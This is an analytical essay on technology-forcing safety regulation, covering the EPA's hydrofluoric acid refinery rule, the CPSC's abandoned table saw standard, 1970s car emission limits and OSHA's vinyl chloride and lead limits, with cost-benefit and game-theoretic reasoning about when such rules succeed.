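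The group of 662 facilities had 91 of the 335 accidents with offsite effects over the ten years, although it made up less than 6 percent of registered facilities. A facility in the group was about six times as likely as one outside it to have such an accident, so the 2024 rule was aimed at roughly the right facilities. The agency points out that most of these accidents happened outside the group, which is true but also misleading, because the group is small.

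The agency also compares hydrofluoric acid with other chemicals. Facilities that use it averaged 0.032 accidents a year, and several other substances, including phosgene, had higher rates. Ten-year accident costs for hydrofluoric acid were also not much higher than for other regulated substances. These figures are a good guide to everyday leaks, but a poor guide to how many people a large release would kill, because they include one only if it happened during those ten years.

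The 43 refineries with hydrofluoric acid units averaged 1.42 accidents each between 2014 and 2023, and the accidents cost an average of $31.8 million per refinery. But the EPA says that six of the refineries accounted for 89 percent of the costs, and it tentatively concludes that most of the others are managing the risk well.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a few refineries would account for most of the costs even if all 43 were equally dangerous. Suppose each had a 1.5 percent chance of a very expensive accident every year. Over ten years, about six of them (14 percent) would have at least one. Those six would account for most of the costs, and the other 37 would look well managed when they had only been lucky. The concentration of costs therefore can't show which refineries are better run, though some no doubt are.

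The figures also appear to cover whole refineries, not just their acid units. At 1.42 accidents each, the 43 refineries had about 61 accidents in ten years. All 139 facilities that use hydrofluoric acid, including refineries, had only about 45 accidents involving the chemical, so at least 16 of the refinery accidents must have involved something other than the acid. The record is better evidence of how often refineries have accidents of any kind than of how well they contain the acid.

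### The break-even calculation

The EPA's strongest economic argument compares the cost of the 2024 rule with the damage it might prevent. Accidents at the 662 facilities cost an average of $277.6 million a year. The protective measures would cost about $168.7 million a year, so to pay for themselves they would have to cut accident costs by about 60 percent:

168.7 / 277.6 = 0.61

Including the analysis and the practicability assessment raises the cost to $208.9 million and the required reduction in damage to about 75 percent. The agency says it knows of no data suggesting that the measures would reduce the damage by even half.

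This is a serious objection to the whole rule. One passive measure at each plant may well prevent much less than half of the damage. The EPA also argues that plants already have several layers of protection, which together may work as well as some inherently safer technologies, in which case one more layer would add little.

But the calculation covers hundreds of chemical plants as well as refineries, and it does not evaluate replacing hydrofluoric acid. Accident costs are also concentrated in the 43 refineries, which make up 6 percent of the facilities but account for roughly half of the costs. At $31.8 million each, their costs come to about $1.37 billion of the group's ten-year total of $2.78 billion.

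A rule limited to these refineries would have a much lower break-even point. If protective measures cost the same at every facility, the 43 refineries would together pay about $11 million a year. Their accidents cost about $137 million a year, so the measures would need to cut that by 8 percent to break even. Refineries are large and would probably pay more than the average, but even at five times the average, the required cut would be only 40 percent. But a barrier around the acid unit would do nothing about an explosion elsewhere in the refinery, so even an 8 percent cut might be hard to achieve.

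The agency acknowledges that its accident costs leave out some kinds of damage it has not valued in money. Counting them would lower the break-even point further, by an unknown amount.

### New hazards from safer technology

Any large change to a chemical process can introduce dangers that engineers didn't foresee, which the EPA calls risk-shifting. A technology can be safer in one respect and worse in another. If a waterworks stores less chlorine, for example, it will need more deliveries, and a hose can come loose during any of them. A refinery that replaces its alkylation unit has to do heavy construction work near flammable gases and then train its staff to run unfamiliar equipment.

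Requiring a technology is riskiest when the technology is new. The ionic liquid has a short commercial record, so it would be risky for a regulator to require every refinery to adopt it. Engineers can study decades of experience with sulfuric acid and plan for the hazards they find.

Risk-shifting is also a weak reason for leaving the decision to owners. The EPA expects them to switch to safer technologies when practical, and a voluntary conversion brings the same new hazards as a compulsory one. A careful review before the change reduces those hazards in either case.

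### The evidence from New Jersey

New Jersey's chemical safety programme requires some plants to study inherently safer technology. The EPA rescinded a similar federal requirement in 2019, partly because states and localities with such requirements did not have lower accident rates than the country as a whole. The agency concluded that a national requirement would probably not reduce accidents.

By 2022 the EPA had changed its mind. After comments from New Jersey's environmental department, it noted that the state had only zero to two accidents a year in the relevant industries, too few for a meaningful comparison. It therefore gave more weight to case studies, its own technical judgement and the views of the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. In its 2026 proposal, the EPA again describes the state and local data as limited.

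The agency was right in 2022 that such small numbers are weak evidence. Suppose New Jersey would have averaged ten accidents a decade without its programme, and the programme halved the risk. To meet the usual statistical standard, in which luck alone would produce so good a result less than 5 percent of the time, the state would need four accidents or fewer in the decade. Even a programme that halved the risk would meet that standard only about 44 percent of the time.

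The New Jersey record therefore doesn't show whether the studies work. The proposal would produce some better evidence, because companies designing new processes would have to report which safer designs they considered, which they adopted and why they rejected the rest. But the EPA would not get this information about the 43 existing refineries.

### What ten years can show about a mass release

All of these comparisons count accidents that happened, but the strongest reason to replace hydrofluoric acid is to prevent an accident that may be very rare. Forty-three refineries over ten years make 430 refinery-years, barely more than the 400 plant-years that were too few to distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

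That difference could decide whether conversion is worth the money. If a mass release killed 1,000 people and the EPA valued each life at $10 million, the loss would be $10 billion. The table shows the expected loss at one refinery over 30 years, without discounting future losses. The probabilities and the death toll are invented for illustration.

| Yearly chance of a mass release | Expected loss over 30 years | Worth converting at $50 million? | Worth converting at $900 million? |
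|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $300 million | Yes | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $30 million | No | No |

On these assumptions, the EPA would be wrong to require every refinery to convert, because conversion would cost too much at the most expensive sites even if the risk is high. But if the higher risk estimate is correct, it would also be wrong to require no conversions, since some refineries could convert cheaply. Whether conversion is justified would also depend on location, because a release near a dense city could kill far more than 1,000 people, while one in open country might kill nobody.

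The EPA cannot get the missing probability from the accident record, so it would have to estimate it from engineering evidence, such as how pipes corrode and whether the same fire could disable all of the unit's protections. It would then have to make a separate estimate for each refinery or accept a rule that fits some refineries badly.

One of the alternatives on which the EPA has asked for comments would deal with part of this problem. A facility could ask the agency's head to exempt it from adopting protective measures if it showed how it was controlling the risk in another way. The same arrangement could work for replacing the acid. Refineries would have to convert by a set date unless they proved that their costs were too high or their neighbours too far away to justify it. The owner would still contribute its knowledge of the plant, but the EPA would make the final decision. The EPA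 would need staff who could judge the applications, and every refinery facing a large bill would have a reason to apply.

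## When only one technology can pass the test: table saws

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household products, can require a product to achieve a certain result but, unlike the EPA, cannot prescribe its design. It worked for years on a performance standard for table saws, which injure tens of thousands of Americans a year, but formally dropped it in September 2025. Its acting chairman said the standard would have forced every manufacturer to use one company's patented technology.

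### A saw that senses skin

A table saw has a spinning circular blade that sticks up through a table. The user pushes wood into the blade by hand. Sometimes a finger touches the blade, or the wood catches on it and drags the hand in.

In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate in physics, invented a way to stop a table saw's blade before it does much damage. Commissioner Robert Adler described it in a statement attached to CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2017). The saw applies a small voltage to the blade. When a hand touches it, the signal changes and a brake jams a block of aluminium into the teeth. The blade stops in less than five milliseconds and its momentum pulls it below the table, so the user gets a small cut instead of losing a finger. The user then has to buy a new brake cartridge for about $95, and usually a new blade. Wet wood and metal also conduct electricity,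 so the user has to switch the system off before cutting them.

Gass tried to license his invention to the established toolmakers. Most thought it was too expensive and feared liability if it failed, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. In April 2003 he and his partners petitioned the commission to require this kind of protection on table saws, and the next year their company, SawStop, began selling its own saws. Both sides had a stake in the argument over his patents, because the rule stood to benefit Gass and hurt his competitors.

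### The 3.5-millimetre test

The commission published its last version of the standard in the Federal Register (2023). A tester would move a probe representing a finger towards the spinning blade at 1 metre per second. The saw would pass if it cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into the probe.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private body that writes safety standards, had set 4 millimetres as the boundary between simple finger wounds, which generally heal without complications, and complex ones, which need more serious medical attention. The commission's staff subtracted half a millimetre because the probe has no outer layer of skin.

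The probe's speed makes the test hard. At 1 metre per second, it travels a millimetre every millisecond, so a saw that reacts only on contact has about 3.5 milliseconds to stop the blade or move it out of the way. A blade guard doesn't help, because the test measures what happens after the probe reaches the blade.

At least two saws could pass the test. In the staff's tests, a SawStop saw cut between 1.5 and 2.8 millimetres into the probe, and a Bosch saw, which uses a small explosive charge to drop the blade, cut between 1.8 and 2.5 millimetres. Because products already met the standard, it was not technology-forcing.

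In principle, manufacturers could meet the standard by any method. They could even use their own probe and test procedure, as long as these gave accurate results. Commissioner Elliot Kaye called the 2017 version "about as broad a performance standard as could be developed."

### What the commission had to prove

Section 7 of the Consumer Product Safety Act allows the commission to set performance or labelling requirements if they are reasonably necessary to prevent or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury. Section 9 requires the commission to find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk. If industry has adopted a voluntary standard for the same risk, the commission must also find that the standard won't reduce the risk enough or that too few firms are likely to comply. Before making these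 findings, it has to consider how to achieve its aim with the least harm to competition.

The commission moved slowly. It took until October 2011 to issue an advance notice on whether the risk was unreasonable. It proposed a standard in May 2017, after a 3-to-2 vote, and a revised one in November 2023, after a 3-to-1 vote. Kaye blamed the early delays on political gamesmanship, tight budgets and a period when the commission had too few members to act.

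The statute doesn't define "unreasonable." Commissioner Joseph Mohorovic, who voted against the 2017 proposal, argued that the risk was reasonable because anyone can see that a spinning blade is dangerous. Buyers who wanted more protection could already pay for it, and most had decided not to. This argument is stronger for table saws than for refineries, since the person who buys the saw is often the one who gets hurt, whereas a refinery's neighbours have no say in which acid it uses. But some people are hurt by saws they had no say in buying. Kaye told the story of Josh Ward, an Oregon student who was cutting a board for his high school's woodwork class in 2012 when the saw pulled in his hand. He needed more than 1,000 stitches.

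### Better guards, same injuries

From January 2010, UL's voluntary industry standard required new table saws to have a modular blade guard, which users can take off and put back more easily, and a riving knife, a curved plate that stops the cut wood from pinching the blade. These saws gradually replaced older ones, but hospital emergency departments treated about 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and about 30,000 in 2021. The commission found no statistically significant trend in the number of injuries, their severity or the rate per saw.

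But the commission's own study of injuries in 2017 found that saws without the new guards were about seven times as likely to be involved in an injury. If the guards accounted for all of that difference, they would have cut the injury rate by about 43 percent even if only half the saws in use had them, and the commission says most now do. Allowing for growth in the number of saws, there would have been roughly 20,000 injuries in 2021, well below the commission's range of 24,100 to 35,900.

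People may have used their saws more over the decade, which would hide some of the improvement. Careful people may also have been more likely to buy the new saws. The study covered only one year, and investigators couldn't identify the type of guard in about a fifth of the injuries.

The best explanation for the flat trend is that people take the guards off, often because some cuts are impossible with a guard in place. In the 2017 study, the guard was off in 22 of 25 injuries on saws with the new type of guard and 91 of 102 on saws with the old type, or close to nine in ten for both. These small numbers can't rule out some benefit from the new design, but they support the commission's view that a guard can't solve the problem if users keep removing it.

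In 2015 and 2016, UL held ballots on adding a limit on the depth of cut to its voluntary standards, and both failed.

### Whether the rule was worth its cost

The commission estimated that its rule would prevent or reduce the severity of 49,176 injuries a year. That figure is an upper limit, because it is the commission's estimate of all blade injuries that received medical treatment in 2017, in emergency departments or elsewhere. The rule would have applied only to new saws, and a typical cabinet saw, the heaviest of the main types, lasts 24 years. The commission also assumed that the technology would eliminate only 90 percent of the cost of injuries.

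That cost came to $3.97 billion a year, 69 percent of it for pain and suffering. Against this, the commission weighed the costs of redesign, parts and lost sales. The cheapest saws would have more than doubled in price, to $400 or more, and total sales could have fallen by 17 to 50 percent. The commission estimated net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. The Consumer Federation of America (2024), which supported the rule, praised the analysis as rigorous.

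However, the commission reduced the benefit of a bench saw, the small portable type, from $3,503 to $3,153 to allow for the 90 percent figure, but then mistakenly used the larger number to calculate net benefits. It did the same for the other types. Correcting this lowers the range to about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, but the benefits are still well above the costs.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the new guards work. If they were as effective as the 2017 study suggested, many of the injuries the commission expected the rule to prevent would have disappeared anyway as people replaced their saws. The commission said the result would then "not be strongly negative and could be positive." The economic case therefore depended heavily on giving more weight to the flat injury trend than to the study.

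### One supplier

The commission announced on August 20, 2025, that it would withdraw the proposal. President Trump had removed its three Democratic members in May, and a resignation two days after the announcement left Acting Chairman Peter Feldman as the only commissioner (Morrison Foerster, *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”*, 2025). The commission published the formal notice in the Federal Register (2025) on September 29, giving no reason except that it no longer intended to issue a final rule.

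CPSC (2026) gave Feldman's reasons in a list of his first-year achievements. It said the rule "would have mandated a single patented active-injury-mitigation technology" and given "de facto monopoly power" to a foreign company. (TTS, a German firm, bought SawStop in 2017.) An earlier acting chairman, Ann Marie Buerkle, had made much the same objection when she voted against the 2017 proposal.

This misdescribes the text of the proposal, which named no technology. But a manufacturer needs a design that it can legally sell as well as one that passes the test. Bosch had a design that passed but could not legally sell it. SawStop took Bosch to the US International Trade Commission, which found in January 2017 that Bosch had infringed two patents and barred its saws from import. The companies settled in 2018, but Bosch then said it had no plans to return to the US market with the technology, according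 to Feldman (2023), a letter to SawStop and its owner.

Supporters of the rule could point to newer designs. Felder, a maker of professional machines, sells a saw that detects a hand before it touches the blade and pulls the blade down by reversing the polarity of two electromagnets. The commission cited this system as evidence that a performance standard would encourage innovation. Felder offers it only on its most expensive sliding saw, which costs more than $25,000. Woodworking Network reported that Felder and another manufacturer, Altendorf, had got around SawStop's patents, but SawStop evidently disagreed about Felder, which it sued in May 2024.

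Some of SawStop's patents have expired, including two between the 2017 and 2023 proposals. But Gass had more than 100 patents related to the technology as of 2016, and a competitor can lose in court for infringing just one that is still in force. US patents normally last 20 years from filing, which limits how long a monopoly can survive. The commission acknowledged that a single supplier dominated the technology, and it proposed to wait 36 months before enforcing the standard, instead of the usual maximum of 180 days, to give competitors time to develop or license a system.

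In February 2024, SawStop (2024) offered to release one more patent, number 9,724,840, to the public. Its chief executive, Matt Howard, said opponents had identified this patent as their main obstacle. But SawStop would release it only on the day the rule took effect, so competitors would have had to prepare their new saws while the patent was still in force.

The offer also didn't cover the rest of the portfolio. Feldman and Dziak (2024), in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*, pointed out that the lawsuit against Felder involved three other patents. At a commission hearing, Howard had said "We are not a gatekeeper" and declined to commit to licensing the others. The lawsuit gave competitors good reason to expect a legal fight if they tried to design their own saws, though it doesn't prove that none could have done so.

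This evidence suggests Feldman was largely right about the first few years. Bench saws make up about 79 percent of sales, and SawStop was the only company selling one in the United States that could pass the test. For most of the market, the performance standard would have worked like a design standard, and manufacturers would also have had to pay a royalty.

That may not have justified abandoning the rule. The commission estimated royalties at about 8 percent of a saw's wholesale price but left them out of its costs because they transfer money between parties. Even with the highest estimate of the other costs, a bench saw's benefits would exceed its costs by $1,943, so if royalties are counted as a cost, SawStop could have charged several hundred dollars per saw without wiping out the gain. This calculation assumes that the older guards-only standard had failed, and very high prices would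 also have led more people to keep old saws or build dangerous ones at home.

### A weaker test or a licence

The commission could have made the test easier by allowing a deeper cut or using a slower probe. The slower probe is more promising, because the depth limit was already just short of the point at which a blade can damage nerves and arteries. Data that Gass submitted in 2012 suggested that hands are unlikely to approach the blade faster than 0.368 metres per second. At that speed a saw would have about 9.5 milliseconds to react instead of 3.5, which might allow simpler mechanisms. But a saw designed for the slower test would give less protection when wood drags a hand into the blade at high speed.

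Neither change would have dealt with the patents, which kept Bosch's saw out of the country even though it comfortably passed the strict test. The Small Business Administration's chief counsel for advocacy suggested letting manufacturers sell ordinary saws if they also offered a model with the new protection, but each manufacturer would still have needed a legal way to make that model.

Compulsory licensing, in which the government orders a patent owner to let others use an invention for a fee, would have addressed the problem directly. The commission has no power to order it or to control prices. Kaye concluded that patent disputes were largely outside the commission's jurisdiction. He was right that the commission couldn't settle them, but section 9 required it to consider the effect on competition, and it could hardly do that without considering who owned the technology.

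The commission had some leverage over SawStop, which wanted the rule. Private standards bodies already use such leverage to secure patent licences. Under a policy of the American National Standards Institute, which UL follows, a body that learns its standard may require a patented invention must first get an assurance from the apparent owner that it will license the patent on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, or that it holds no such patent. In 2017 the commissioners voted unanimously to ask the public whether they should refuse to finalise the rule without a similar promise from SawStop.

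Gass had said that SawStop would license its technology only if the commission issued a rule. In 2019 the head of TTS's North American business declined to work out licence terms until doing so seemed as though it "would not be a futile exercise." Commissioners who opposed the rule objected that there were no terms, while SawStop was waiting for the rule.

The commission could have tried to break this deadlock by announcing that it would adopt the standard once SawStop and TTS signed a binding commitment to license every patent needed to make a compliant saw. Under that commitment, an independent arbitrator would set the fee if the parties couldn't agree. Competitors would still have paid royalties to a rival, and some small firms might have left the market. But SawStop would have had a strong reason to sign, since if it refused, it wouldn't get the rule it had sought since 2003.

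## Technology-forcing rules: standards that no current product meets

A technology-forcing rule sets a standard that no current product meets, whereas at least two table saws could already pass the commission's test. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, describe technology forcing as a strategy for making producers bear the costs their products impose on other people.

A standard can be very strict without forcing technology. The EPA's 2007 diesel limit was very strict, for example, but converters that met it already existed. An agency that wants every firm to match the best technology in use can measure emissions at the cleanest plant, but one that wants to force technology has to predict what engineers will be able to build by the deadline.

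Before 1970, US law on car emissions followed existing technology. Statutes of 1965 and 1967 authorised only limits in line with what was already feasible, according to the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). A carmaker that invented a better control therefore risked a tighter limit on its own cars. In 1967 the cabinet secretary responsible told Congress that "the state of the art has tended to meander along" until regulation gave it a pull. Two years later the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls, and the companies settled.

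### The parts of a forcing rule

On December 31, 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that 1975 model-year cars emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel that helps form smog) than the 1970 limits allowed. The EPA set the new limits at 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile.

That target was far beyond what carmakers knew how to achieve. Ford later offered to meet an interim standard of 19 grams of carbon monoxide and 1.6 grams of hydrocarbons, about half of what 1974 models were allowed to emit. A standard based on the best known technology would probably have been close to Ford's offer. The limits derived from the statute were four to six times stricter.

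To meet the deadline, carmakers had to choose their basic technology by about 1972, because 1975 models would start coming off the production line in 1974 and factories needed about two years to prepare for a new model. Their engineers admitted, however, that they could keep improving the technology after that.

The penalty for missing the deadline was severe, because a manufacturer can't sell a car that fails certification. Congress softened it with what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch." The EPA could suspend the standards for one year if it found that a suspension was essential to the public interest, that the applicant had made all good faith efforts to comply and had shown the technology to be unavailable, and that an ongoing National Academy of Sciences study had not indicated otherwise.

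A waiver like this makes it fairer to set a demanding target. Because the waiver requires a good-faith effort, even a firm that expects to miss the target has a reason to try, and every firm has a reason to document its failures.

To decide who deserved a waiver, the EPA needed its own knowledge of what was technically possible, and it started with little. According to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, the settlement of the 1969 lawsuit created an "information vacuum" by barring carmakers from sharing research on emission controls. The agency spent 1972 to 1975 assessing the technology and holding hearings.

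### Predicting a car that nobody had built

Volvo applied for a suspension in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon followed. The EPA, which had 60 days to decide, gathered results from 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which a car had to keep meeting them.

The EPA refused the suspension anyway. It thought the best system was a catalytic converter containing a noble metal, which helps the pollutants in the exhaust to finish burning. To predict how such a car would perform late in its life, the agency used a simple formula:

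emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

For Ford's cars, the EPA calculated an average deterioration factor of 0.80 for hydrocarbons, which meant that the cars would become cleaner with age. The National Academy had used 2.5. A car that emits 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams per mile at 50,000 miles under the EPA's factor and pass easily, but 0.75 under the Academy's, nearly twice the limit.

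The prediction for General Motors was even weaker. The company had relied mainly on base-metal catalysts, so the EPA had no suitable car on which to base its prediction. Instead, the agency started with the emissions of a General Motors engine without a converter, then estimated how much a converter would reduce them from the efficiency of those tested by other carmakers, mainly Ford.

In 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA. The judges accepted that the EPA could rely on technology still in development if it had good reasons for its prediction. But the EPA had not explained several of its assumptions or estimated its margin of error. The Academy had also concluded that the technology was "not available at this time", although it thought the larger manufacturers might succeed if the government made certain allowances, such as letting owners replace the catalyst.

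The court and the agency also disagreed about whether it would be worse to refuse a suspension wrongly or to grant one wrongly. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that the agency could correct a wrongful refusal by relaxing the standards later, but could hardly withdraw a suspension after manufacturers had relied on it. The judges replied that late relaxation would hurt the company that had tried hardest. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If General Motors failed in 1974, the government would probably loosen the standards for everyone, and Ford would already have tooled up to make cars that performed worse than they had to.

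A year's delay, on the other hand, would do little harm. The Academy pointed out that 1974 models already had to emit 80 percent less hydrocarbon and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. If the 1975 models were expensive and stalled in cold weather, drivers might keep their old, dirtier cars longer.

This is a good argument for the suspension, but the court's approach to the evidence makes it harder for regulators to force new technology, because the companies ran most of the tests. A company that neglects the most promising device will have no successful tests to report, and a court may treat that as evidence that the device is unavailable. General Motors' preference for base metals helped its case, though the company may have had honest reasons for it.

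The EPA then granted the delay and set interim standards. It also had to change the fuel, because lead in gasoline ruins the catalyst and no carmaker could have solved that problem alone. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* describes how the agency's rules required unleaded gasoline in new cars with converters from 1974.

Congress and the EPA both later delayed the final standards. MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, written for the companies that make emission controls, emphasises that carmakers met the interim standards and that pollution from cars had fallen by the mid-1970s. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* emphasises the missed standards and postponed deadlines. The rule clearly failed on its own timetable, but it probably still produced cleaner cars sooner than the 1967 statute would have, since under that statute a manufacturer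 had nothing to gain by proving that a lower limit was feasible.

### The vinyl chloride limit

In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich reported that three men who had worked at its plastics plant in Louisville had died of angiosarcoma of the liver. Doctors saw no more than 20 to 30 cases of this rare cancer a year. The men had worked with vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. By the end of the year regulators knew of 13 deaths, according to the Second Circuit's *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975).

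At the time, the industry worked to a limit of 500 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut this to 50 ppm in April as an emergency measure. Days later, an industry-funded study found the same cancer in mice exposed to 50 ppm. In October, OSHA issued a permanent limit of 1 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour shift. This was about the lowest level that instruments could reliably detect, and OSHA had no evidence that any plant had reached it.

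In March the manufacturers' trade association said that a limit below 50 ppm would mean the "liquidation of a major industry", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects industry warnings it considers false. In July a representative of Hooker Chemical predicted at least 50,000 job losses. The Snell Report, an engineering study that the companies cited in court, concluded that PVC plants could not get below 10 to 15 ppm with any confidence. It projected that the price of vinyl chloride would rise from 7.41 to 12.71 cents a pound if plants had to reach an undetectable level.

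Time's *Of Mice and Men Alarm over Plastics* reported a much larger estimate, that 2.2 million jobs and up to $90 billion in annual sales depended on PVC. These figures measured the total size of the industries that used the plastic, though a reader could easily have taken them for a forecast of what the limit would cost.

The OSHA official in charge wrote that any estimate of the lowest feasible level involved "subjective judgment", because no company had yet tried all the available controls. He also accepted that plants wouldn't get down to 1 ppm in every job. Where they couldn't, the rule required them to reduce exposure as far as practicable and give workers respirators.

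The Second Circuit upheld the limit in January 1975. Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* complained that the judges had dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could comply. They did demand much less of OSHA than the Washington court had demanded of the EPA two years earlier. One justification is that a wrong guess by OSHA would have done less harm. If OSHA had been too optimistic, workers would have spent longer in respirators, whereas a carmaker that failed its test would have had nothing to sell.

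The companies complied within about 18 months. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that they mostly used familiar methods such as sealing leaks, improving ventilation and automating processes. Within a year, one company had also commercialised a new process that stripped leftover vinyl chloride from the plastic and improved production. OSHA's technical consultant had estimated the total cost at around $1 billion, but the industry spent $228 million to $278 million.

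### Forecast and actual costs

The same study compared OSHA's expectations with the results for eight rules, five of which limited workers' exposure to a harmful substance. The table gives the cost for the industry the office examined in each case. Amounts within a row are in dollars of the same year.

| Rule | Forecast cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million |
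| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year |
| Lead in secondary smelters, 1978 | $150 million of investment | At most $20 million by early 1994, with most plants still over the limit |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $23.7 million a year | Slightly more than forecast |
| Formaldehyde in metal foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | About $6 million a year |

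The other three rules dealt with accidents, and their costs are weaker evidence about technology forcing. The office couldn't collect enough data to check the forecast for grain elevators. Hardly anyone adopted the equipment that a rule on power presses permitted, and the savings from a rule on window-cleaning platforms depended on how many tall buildings developers put up.

The cost forecasts in the table for vinyl chloride, cotton dust and formaldehyde were too high even though they came from OSHA or its consultant, so industry exaggeration can't be the whole explanation. OSHA had to convince a court that each limit was feasible, so it based its estimates on conventional equipment. Firms then found cheaper methods. OSHA expected foundries to install more ventilation and enclose their equipment, but most switched to low-formaldehyde resins. The few that improved their ventilation spent considerably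 more than OSHA had predicted.

The foundries are good evidence for letting firms choose their method. If OSHA had required the ventilation it had in mind, the rule would have cost more than forecast, when it actually cost half the forecast. But the resins were already on sale, so the saving came from flexibility rather than from an invention that the rule forced.

The textile figures are harder to interpret because mills were already replacing old machinery to compete with foreign producers, and the new machines happened to create less dust. The rule was cheap partly because the mills were going to spend the money anyway. OSHA couldn't have counted on that in an industry with no reason to modernise.

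### A forcing rule that failed

The low cost of the lead rule was a sign of failure. Secondary smelters recover lead from scrap, mainly old car batteries. In 1978 OSHA cut the permitted amount of lead in the air at these smelters from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre and gave them five years to comply. Most people involved agreed existing equipment could get most plants down to about 100. For the rest of the reduction, OSHA counted partly on a new smelting process from the company Bergsoe and, in the longer run, on extracting lead with chemical solutions instead of furnaces.

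Neither technology worked out. The only American smelter to use the Bergsoe process went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and the chemical method was still "on the horizon" in the 1990s, as it had been in the 1970s. By early 1994 most plants had not even met the old limit of 200. The rule had been meant to clean the air in the plants, but workers had much less lead in their blood because of respirators, protective clothing, better washing facilities and EPA rules that reduced lead in the wider environment.

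OSHA was partly unlucky, because the price of lead fell sharply after 1979, just as smelters also had to pay for new pollution controls. Many small smelters closed. OSHA's inspectors pressed for improvements case by case but seem to have tolerated plants that stayed over the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment thought many more smelters would have closed if they had spent as much as OSHA originally expected. Smelter owners could therefore guess that OSHA would not insist on their meeting the limit.

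### Calling the regulator's bluff

The guess that a regulator will give way can defeat a forcing rule even when firms are able to comply. Suppose two firms can each meet a new standard at a cost of 10. If neither does, the regulator imposes a loss of 100 on each with probability p, and otherwise gives way. If both refuse, each expects to lose 100p, so joint refusal pays when

100p < 10, or p < 0.1

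Enforcing the standard in 1975 would have shut down most of the American car industry. The D.C. Circuit said the EPA had this power in theory but that it "would undoubtedly never be exercised", since about one in seven American jobs depended on making cars. Even the bill's main sponsor expected Congress to step in first.

Making such a penalty harsher can weaken its deterrent effect if the regulator becomes more reluctant to impose it. If doubling the loss from 100 to 200 reduces the probability of the penalty from 8 percent to 2 percent, the expected loss falls from 8 to 4. A fine of 20 that firms consider 80 percent likely has an expected cost of 16, which is enough to make them comply.

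Each firm also has to guess what its rival will do. Suppose p is 0.05, so that joint refusal costs each firm 5, but a firm that holds out alone is certain to lose 100 because the regulator can point to its rival's product. If q is the chance that the rival complies, holding out costs 100q + 5(1 − q) on average. This is more than the 10 that complying costs if q is above about 5 percent. A firm would therefore need to be about 95 percent sure that its rival would refuse before refusing itself, and the easiest way to be that sure is to agree beforehand. The Justice Department had accused the carmakers of such an agreement, so the ban on sharing research may have helped the forcing rule, though it left the EPA short of information.

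This pressure disappears if the regulator would protect a large company that falls behind, as the court expected the government to do for General Motors. Ford would then have paid 10 to comply while General Motors paid nothing. If both firms foresee this, neither will want to comply first.

An outside supplier can break the deadlock. If one could build and test the necessary device for 3 and would make 8 if both firms bought it, the tests would be worth paying for if they raised the chance of those sales by more than 37.5 percentage points. Good results would embarrass a regulator that accepted that the standard was impossible to meet. If they raised p from 0.05 to 0.5, joint refusal would cost each firm 50, and both would do better to buy the device.

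In 1972, makers of catalysts and other emission controls had an incentive to show that a standard could be met, as the inventor of SawStop did when he petitioned for a table saw rule. They ran 116 of the 500 test cars, although the EPA had to subpoena the results. The EPA's administrator suggested that carmakers had slowed progress by not working closely with their suppliers. A regulator should still repeat a supplier's tests, because a company that wants to sell converters has as much reason to be optimistic as a carmaker has to be pessimistic.

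### When forcing is likely to work

OSHA set its limits for both vinyl chloride and lead below what it could show that plants had achieved. PVC makers could get most of the way by applying familiar methods more thoroughly. Only 21 companies made PVC, many of them large, and customers kept buying it. Lead smelters, by contrast, needed a process that had barely been tried, and they lost money whenever the price of lead fell. An agency considering a forcing rule should therefore ask engineers whether they can already describe a route to the target, and ask accountants whether the firms could pay for it in a bad year. The courts later adopted a version of the engineering test, letting OSHA count a technology as feasible if somebody has conceived it and industry can reasonably be expected to refine and distribute it before the deadline.

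The agency also needs a penalty it would be willing to use and evidence from someone other than the firms it regulates. It may have to regulate a related industry as well, as the EPA did with gasoline.

The result must also be easy to measure. An instrument can detect 1 ppm of vinyl chloride, and a laboratory can weigh what a car emits in a mile. But no such measurement could show whether a new technology had made a rare refinery disaster less likely, and a rule meant to force AI safety research might have the same problem.

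People who favour technology-forcing rules tend to cite the cases that worked. Equitable Growth (2016), a think tank article, calls the Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the most famous technology-forcing law in US history, while few people outside the industry have heard of the lead rule for smelters. The Cry Wolf Project publishes warnings that turned out to be wrong, but if a warning persuaded an agency to drop an impossible rule, there would be no outcome to check it against.

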